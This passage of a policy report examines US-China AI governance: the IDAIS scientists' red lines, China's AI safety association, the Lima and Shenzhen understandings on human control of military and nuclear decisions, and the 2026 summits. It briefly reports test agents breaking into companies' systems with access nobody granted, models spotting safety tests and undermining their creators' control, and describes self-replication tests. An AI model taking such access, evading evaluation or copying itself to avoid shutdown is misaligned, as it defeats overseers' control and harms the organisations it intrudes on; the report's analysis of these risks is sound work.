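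The objection is a good reason to borrow individual measures rather than the whole system. A recall of faulty agents, or a rule that a person must approve high-risk actions, works the same way whatever the regulator thinks about free speech. Digital IDs need more care, because a register that traces runaway agents to their operators could also be used to identify dissidents. An American version could require a court order before officials look up an agent's operator.

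## The red lines drawn up by Chinese and Western scientists

American and Chinese regulators can bind only the developers under their jurisdiction. Since 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists has tried to draw red lines, or limits on what AI systems in any country should do or be able to do.

### Five meetings

Four people convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a standard textbook on AI; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI organised the meeting with a research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation.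 The Safe AI Forum has hosted the more recent dialogues.

| Meeting | Main concern | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration and audits of powerful models; shutdown of systems that cross a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for emergencies | Early-warning thresholds, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
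| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tests before release, delayed release, checks on who uses a model |

Most signatories of the first four statements are academics, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Geoffrey Hinton signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai.

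### The five red lines and how to test them

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories agreed that an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. Copying is fairly easy to test. Engineers can put an agent on an isolated network, tell it that they will switch it off, and see whether it moves its weights to a second machine and starts running there. Improvement is harder to judge, because AI already does much of the work of building its successors. Company staff approve that work, so it does not clearly cross the line, but they may approve a whole research programme without understanding each change the AI makes. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio's team judged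 in February, before the break-ins by test agents, that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

The scientists also agreed that an AI system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The word "unduly" is hard to interpret because some power-seeking is acceptable. Nobody minds, for example, if a purchasing agent asks its manager for a larger budget. Engineers can leave an administrator's password where an agent will find it and see whether the agent uses it for a task that does not need it, but this tests for only one kind of unapproved access, not for power-seeking in general. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 took access that no one had given them, apparently to finish their assignments. The scientists did not say whether an agent's motive matters, so it is unclear whether those agents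 crossed the line.

Another red line forbids AI systems from substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can test this by giving harmless but similar tasks to two groups of novices, one with an AI model and one with only the internet, but someone has to decide how large a difference between the groups is "substantial". The London signatories wrote that frontier models give "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols, and outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. Their statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The best models are therefore at or near this line, although making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill.

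The line on hacking is the easiest to test. It forbids AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or similar harm. Engineers can build a replica of a company's network, let an agent attack it and estimate what the damage would have cost. The best models of 2026 have very probably crossed this line. The London signatories reported in April that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. That summer, test agents broke into real companies. The line forbids the ability to do serious damage, so it does not matter whether those break-ins cost much.

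Finally, an AI system should not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it could or would cross the other lines. Tests can expose only the models that deceive badly. The scientists wrote in Shanghai that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) adds that models have learned to tell safety tests from ordinary use, which makes good results less reassuring. Models have thus deceived people in particular cases, but nobody can say with confidence whether any of them does so consistently.

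The red lines on copying, hacking and deception forbid an ability even if the system never uses it. This is strict, since a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at breaking into it. In Shanghai the scientists called instead for red lines on actions that AI must never take. In London they accepted that some models would have advanced hacking skills and asked developers to check who was using them. The newer approach is more realistic but requires more supervision. Developers can test for an ability before release, but they have to watch for forbidden actions for as long as a system runs, and they cannot do that when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

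### What governments and developers would have to do

In the Ditchley statement, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to register models above a certain level of ability, require independent audits and keep the means to shut down any system that crossed a red line, including all its copies. The shutdown demand is impossible to meet for open-weight models. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing they also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit found that their rules fell short of a common standard. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let outsiders judge its laws.

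The Venice proposals, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), are more detailed. They introduce *early-warning thresholds*, levels of ability that suggest a model is approaching a red line. For example, an agent that can copy itself when given passwords has not crossed the line, but it might once it learns to steal them. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the system is safe, and governments could forbid further training until independent experts approved it. Each country would run this process itself, and the authorities would work towards recognising each other's decisions.

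The weak point is the safety case, because the signatories admit that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist. If regulators took "high-confidence" literally, developers could not deploy such systems. Some signatories might welcome that, but the proposal would then be much more like a halt than a safety inspection.

In London the scientists turned to dangers that governments already recognise. They predicted that within a year criminals and terrorists with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities of states. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They asked for legally binding thresholds that would trigger tests and delay a model's release, especially if its weights would be public. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data,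 and companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen customers' requests. Each leading AI country, they said, should be able to evaluate models itself, which suits rivals because neither has to hand its models to the other. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the dangers that might follow.

### The Chinese signatories

Some of the leading Chinese signatories have the attention of government officials, though none is an official. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He left for the United States in 1967 and returned in 2004 to join Tsinghua, where many founders of Chinese AI companies have since studied (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Xi has praised Yao's work in a public letter. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said that people had found a way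 to "create a new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who ranks loss of control above other AI risks, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council and directs a municipal AI safety institute in Beijing. According to MIRI, Zeng said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that no one had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Zhang Ya-Qin has experience running a large technology company. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. She heads the Tsinghua centre that holds the unofficial dialogue with Brookings.

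### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these people also helped to create China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace its origin through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts began discussing one of their own. In July 2024 the Party leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, and some even set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which spared the government from choosing among them. It made its debut at the Paris AI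 summit in February 2025.

CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own and no power to test models, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. An American official who wanted a Chinese partner for technical work would have to approach the association's members separately. Some of them, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but the US government has restricted exports to another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

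The association's official standing has since become a little clearer. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at an event in July 2025, an official from the state planning agency confirmed for the first time that the association had government support. At the same event, the association released a new version of the Chinese companies' safety pledge, with 22 signatories, up from 17. The pledge now includes a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but does not define these risks.

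### Traces in official texts

CnAISDA's launch document contains the clearest borrowing. In Beijing the scientists had wanted governments to have a view of the most advanced AI and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the launch document repeats this almost word for word, but replaces governments with the international community. It also calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", as the Venice statement does. Yao and Xue signed both statements and then helped to build the association, so the statements surely influenced the document, although part of that influence is the two men repeating what they had already signed. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese version mentions only giving early warning about dangerous systems, which is weaker because officials would have to decide for themselves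 when to act.

The red lines probably also influenced Shanghai AI Laboratory, though less directly. Its 2025 risk framework uses red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, cyberattacks and deception, and its researchers have tested 18 models against them. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue and wrote the framework with Concordia AI, whose head signed the Shanghai statement. But Western developers were already using similar thresholds. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented his best-known idea, that safety should advance as fast as capability, soon after METR published a similar graph.

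There is much less evidence that the dialogues influenced the Party leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI, and Xi repeated the list in his July 2026 speech. The list resembles the Venice statement, but Chinese officials use the same terms for floods and epidemics. The phrase about keeping AI always under human control is older than the dialogues. It appears in ethical norms that a government advisory committee under Xue published in 2021, so Xue may have influenced the Party without the dialogues. The Party may also mean something different by human control. DigiChina notes that an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, treats it more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

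Chinese leaders also hear warnings from people outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 and had signed none of the first four statements, said in July that year that AI might exceed human control once it directs its own training. But access to leaders is weak evidence of influence. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) shows the city's Party secretary, a Politburo member, receiving Hinton during the Shanghai dialogue. The secretary called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development.

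The scientists had less success in Washington. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA debuted, Vice President JD Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

### How much the signatures are worth

None of the signatories can commit a government. FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but this does not commit them to anything, and the account comes from people who helped organise the dialogues. A later campaign, which Hinton and Bengio also support, urged governments to agree on binding red lines by 2026, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had not adopted any such list.

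Defenders of the dialogues point to the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and with the conferences where Soviet and Western scientists later met. Those scientists had no authority to negotiate either, but their ideas and contacts were useful when governments were ready to talk. The comparison is fair, though Noema's publisher co-hosted the Venice meeting and has an interest in making it.

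Another doubt is that the organisers mostly invite people who are already worried. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, as Silicon UK reported, but agreement is unsurprising in such a group. Even so, Tsinghua AIR says that only some of the participants at Ditchley signed. No signatory of the first four statements gave OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an employer, although the red lines would apply to their models. Worried scientists can still design a good test, because whether an agent copies itself to another machine does not depend on what the tester believes about extinction.

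The Chinese scientists do not all agree. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the Beijing statement and a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he now prefers to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who signed none of the first four statements, sees a basic conflict between intelligence and control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom. Fu Ying has publicly disputed Bengio's warnings about open-weight models, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. The disagreement over open-weight models matters most, because a red line that exempted them would exempt much of China's industry.

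Some Americans doubt that the Chinese concern is real. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risks in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* answers that most of the speeches it examines were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. It also acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety for prestige, and that none can openly contradict the Party. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that the Party treats Chinese AI as a tool for political control and competition with other powers. Even if the scientists are sincere, they could therefore fail to persuade the Chinese leadership.

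Sincerity would matter less if outsiders could repeat tests of AI models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong recommends such tests, along with records that a developer cannot secretly alter, but accepts that where to draw red lines will remain a political decision. For example, scientists can measure how often a model copies itself without permission, but American and Chinese officials would have to decide what rate is unacceptable.

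## The 2024 and 2026 understandings on human decisions over nuclear and military force

Only governments can make their armed forces keep to the red lines that scientists propose. The American and Chinese governments have reached two understandings about AI and the use of force. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first, on nuclear weapons, in November 2024. Donald Trump and Xi reached the second, on military action more broadly, in November 2026.

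### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, diplomats and experts from the two countries met behind closed doors in Geneva for their governments' first formal dialogue on the subject. The large American delegation, which included Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

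The two governments described the meeting separately the next day (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Washington had complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not specify the misuse. Beijing had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions. Both acknowledged that AI poses risks, but each had used much of the meeting to object to the other's conduct.

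In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

No second round followed. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese found talk of extreme risks abstract, because they expected AI to spread through their economy in specific applications and did not expect a sudden leap to general intelligence. Remler doubts that they were so indifferent. He thinks Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely and lag behind because they lack compute, not because they chose a different goal.

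After the American election, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found it "far more laissez-faire" about AI. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. The governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva.

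### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," a position China had never stated before.

That sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun before the Geneva talks. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Geneva meeting probably did not touch on nuclear decisions.

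The two countries had to negotiate over a principle that hardly any reasonable person disputes because, Sullivan explains, Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see an American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing to it China would expose a difference with its partner.

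China has other reasons for suspicion. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational nuclear warheads, while the United States deployed 1,770. China may reasonably fear that talks about nuclear risk will turn into talks about keeping its arsenal small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow reached their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear tests within nine months.

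It is unclear what changed Beijing's mind. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that, as the reporter described it, rejected the use of AI in nuclear launches. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan replied that the two governments had not had this agreement at Woodside and now had it, and he left the reporter "to fill in the gaps."

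China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words about human control and nuclear weapons in its account of the meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Both governments placed the sentence in a passage about AI, but neither mentioned AI in the sentence itself. The state news agency Xinhua made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which refers to human control "instead of AI".

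The Americans also wrote that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The Chinese account leaves this out. Each government writes its own summary and may have chosen different highlights, but the omission could also mean that Beijing wanted to limit the understanding to nuclear weapons.

In both texts, the leaders affirmed or stressed a "need" but did not promise to act on it. Later descriptions are often stronger than the original wording. CNAS, for example, says Xi agreed to ensure that humans would always make the final decision.

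### Where AI could still enter a launch decision

The table shows the stages of the decision, from a satellite detecting a possible nuclear attack on either country to that country launching a missile in response. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and much of that time passes before a president is told.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
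|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Pick out a launch from sunlight, fires and other false signals | No |
| Warning | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine the data and estimate the probability of an attack | No |
| Advice | Commanders present the leader with options | Predict the results of each option and rank them | No |
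| Order | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Make the decision | Yes, a human must control it |
| Execution | Crews check the order and launch | Relay the order, plan the flight path, guide the missile | Only in part: no launch without a human decision, but machines may carry it out |

A leader can therefore control the decision and still depend on machines for almost everything known about the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real surprise attack would come on one day in 100,000, false alarms are ten times as common as attacks, and an alarm has only a one in eleven chance of being real. A president who hears that the system is right 99.99% of the time could easily believe that the attack is almost certainly real.

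Experienced officers can correct for this, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a Soviet satellite warning to be false. They would find it harder if an AI system had already weighed the evidence and given them a single confident figure. AI might also reduce false alarms, which is a good reason to use it at this stage. The Lima sentence gives no guidance on how far to trust AI here.

The sentence also leaves open which human must be in control. A president could hand the authority to one general or to many. The sentence appears to rule out a machine that would retaliate by itself after an attack had killed the country's leaders, but a government that wanted such a machine might argue that whoever switched it on had already made the decision to retaliate.

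AI outside the nuclear chain of command could also cause a crisis that no human chose to start, in which a human would still make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. For example, an AI agent might break into a warning system while looking for something else, or autonomous drones might destroy a radar that the other side uses to detect nuclear missiles.

### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

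Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or Super Intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Asked how this fitted with the race for AI, he said it had nothing to do with competition and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

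These three versions would restrict an army differently. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, including where a single drone flies. The second covers only major actions but forbids AI from carrying them out autonomously. The third is the weakest because it requires human involvement only in the decision to launch, not human control of the system afterward. A commander who launched a thousand drones and then lost contact with them would meet this requirement, even though nobody could stop the operation.

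VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents alongside Bessent's, doesn't mention military decisions. It says Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". In Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump speaks only of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication. The Lima sentence appears in both governments' records, while the Shenzhen understanding depends on what one American official, who does not run the armed forces, said in an interview.

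TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

"Major" could refer to an operation's size or to its possible consequences. If it refers to size, an invasion or a barrage of missiles would count, but an autonomous boat that sinks one patrol vessel would not, even though that might start a war in the Taiwan Strait. If it refers to possible consequences, the boat would count, but commanders would have to guess in advance which small actions might escalate. A cyberattack is hard to classify on either reading. It may shut down a city's power without moving any soldiers, and hackers already leave much of their work to AI agents.

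"Involved" is just as broad. A commander might choose an area and let drones find their own targets there. A supervisor might watch the drones and be able to call them off. An officer might approve a list of targets that software has drawn up, or examine the evidence for each target before approving it. A human is involved in all of these cases, but the officer who examines the evidence is far more likely to catch a mistake. Examining evidence also takes time. If software proposed 1,000 targets in a day, one team checking them around the clock would have less than 90 seconds for each.

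### What the two armies are doing

American forces used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. CNAS considers this an advantage over the Chinese military, whose ambitions for AI it describes as "clear but untested". It also reports that armies have used AI to plan strikes and choose targets in the Middle East and Ukraine. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as militaries adopt AI, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

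Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI largely so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries and act before they can. Liao supports the understanding between Trump and Xi. He argues that unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He admits that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

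Speed makes conventional weapons harder to agree on than nuclear ones. Neither government gains much by letting a machine order a nuclear attack, so each has reason to keep a human in charge whatever the other does. In a battle between drones, the side that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose. Each army would like the other to wait but is tempted not to wait itself, which makes this closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a drone that needs human approval to fire looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

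In their CNAS article, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler suggest that talks start with accidents. They ask what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship collides with the other's. Such talks could help each side tell a malfunction from an attack without requiring either to give up weapons. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, and recommend vigilance.

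### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Both states also have to take positions in the UN talks, held in Geneva since 2014, on *lethal autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Any one country can block a proposal there, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most often blocked treaty talks.

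The General Assembly in New York votes by majority. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States was one of five that voted against it, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). In December 2024, the United States had not been among the three states that opposed a milder resolution, which only arranged further meetings.

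In Geneva the following month, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to making it binding.

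China did not vote against the October resolution. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it favoured a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined these partly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on that definition would barely restrict China. The definition does address controllability directly, though, unlike Bessent's wording.

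The American position does not strictly contradict the Shenzhen understanding, since a government can accept that a human should take part in major operations and still refuse a treaty about every weapon that picks its own targets. But the American vote suggests that Washington wants to decide for itself what human involvement means. Because the understanding is oral and its terms are undefined, both governments are free to do so.

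### Sun Chenghao's proposal

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a May 2026 proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS to build on the Lima sentence. The two governments would extend the understanding to Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers, bring it into the UN, and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear forces. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there.

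Britain and France would be easy to include, because they joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. Russia would be harder. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an opportunity in Shenzhen, where the three met for the first time and issued a joint declaration. In it, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists four points from the declaration, none of which concerns AI or human control of nuclear decisions. The declaration set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

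Making the understanding more detailed would be more useful than adding countries to it, since more signatories wouldn't fill the gaps in the Lima sentence. Operating rules could fill some of them. For instance, each country could require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before a warning reaches its leader, and require that officers see the underlying data as well as the AI's conclusion. It could keep AI off the equipment that transmits launch orders. Crews could also practise regularly with the AI switched off, so they don't forget how to judge warnings themselves.

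Neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system to check that it was following such rules. Sullivan observes that counting algorithms is very different from counting missiles. But these rules would need less checking than a limit on weapons, because a country that secretly ignored them would make its own false alarms more dangerous and gain little military advantage, much as a Soviet general would have gained little by removing the lock from a bomb. Each side could describe its procedures in general terms and let the other copy what it found useful. The same month, Stokes and Remler similarly urged both governments to let experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice.

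### What the promises cost

Critics can fairly object that each government promised only what it already intended to do. The month before Lima, the Biden administration had issued its own prohibition on this use of AI, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes. The American rule was broader than the Lima sentence because it also kept humans involved in the steps critical to informing and executing a president's decision. China's leaders insist on the Party's command of the army and were very unlikely to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so.

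The objection is strong with regard to military plans. But if Sullivan is right that the sentence revealed a difference between China and Russia, it did China some diplomatic harm. A government that did not care about the subject at all would probably have avoided that harm.

Sullivan's main defence was that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. He later called the Lima sentence "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two governments could agree on something about AI. Events over the next two years offer limited support for this defence. Nothing came of the sentence while the Trump administration was uninterested, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived talks in 2026. The Shenzhen understanding then went further than the Lima sentence by covering much more than nuclear weapons, but it was vaguer and unwritten.

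The written sentence has been more useful to people who want to go further. Sun, Stokes and Remler all start from it, and a Chinese scholar can more safely recommend operating rules for nuclear AI when Xi has already endorsed the principle behind them. Bessent's interview is much less useful to them until Beijing confirms what he said.

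## The 2026 Trump–Xi summits and the AI dialogue

In its first year, the second Trump administration bargained with China over chips and tariffs but showed little interest in discussing AI safety. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and other software. By late November Trump and Xi had met three times, and their governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI.

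### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group at first, and Chinese companies got no early access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected the model was hype, or a pretext for keeping technology from China. Later, she writes, they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed.

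This was mostly a fear of what someone might do with an obedient model, and only partly of losing control, but it still gave Beijing a reason to talk. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that before Trump's visit in May, China suggested a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. White House officials also thought that models like Mythos made a channel of communication essential. Expectations were low, partly because neither country's finance ministry specialises in AI.

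On 19 May, after Trump had left Beijing, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes interviews in which Trump and Bessent had discussed the subject. Bessent wanted a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese spokesman spoke more broadly of developing and governing AI for the good of humanity. Trump said he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor.

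### Shanghai in July

Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). He called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and urged countries to prevent its abuse and keep it "always under human control". The conference chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminals who use AI.

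China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Some people in Washington saw the new organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains. The speech about a shared danger was therefore also part of a contest over who would lead the response.

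The two governments spent much of the summer arguing over particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to the leading American models that people in Washington suspected Moonshot of distilling them, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and AI hegemonism. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned employees from using the model at work. Xiao also mentions a case of cooperation that no government had arranged. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident.

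### New York and Washington in September

The new dialogue held its first session in New York during tariff negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade teams, discussed AI as part of their eighth round of economic talks, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On Monday 21 September, Bessent told reporters that the mechanism would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The next day Trump announced that his administration would call AI "Super Intelligence", and the dialogue was renamed by the end of the week.

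Before Xi came to the White House on Thursday, Trump wrote on social media that Super Intelligence would be a big topic, but said, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was also China's position and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. After he arrived, Xi listed AI first among the subjects for discussion and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep its development under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

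Afterwards Trump gave reporters a different account of the Chinese position. In Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he says that the Chinese want to stop American progress because the United States is so far ahead. He also says both that the two sides discussed the subject at length and that they did not spend much time on it, so it is hard to tell from his remarks what Xi asked for in private.

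### The American and Chinese texts

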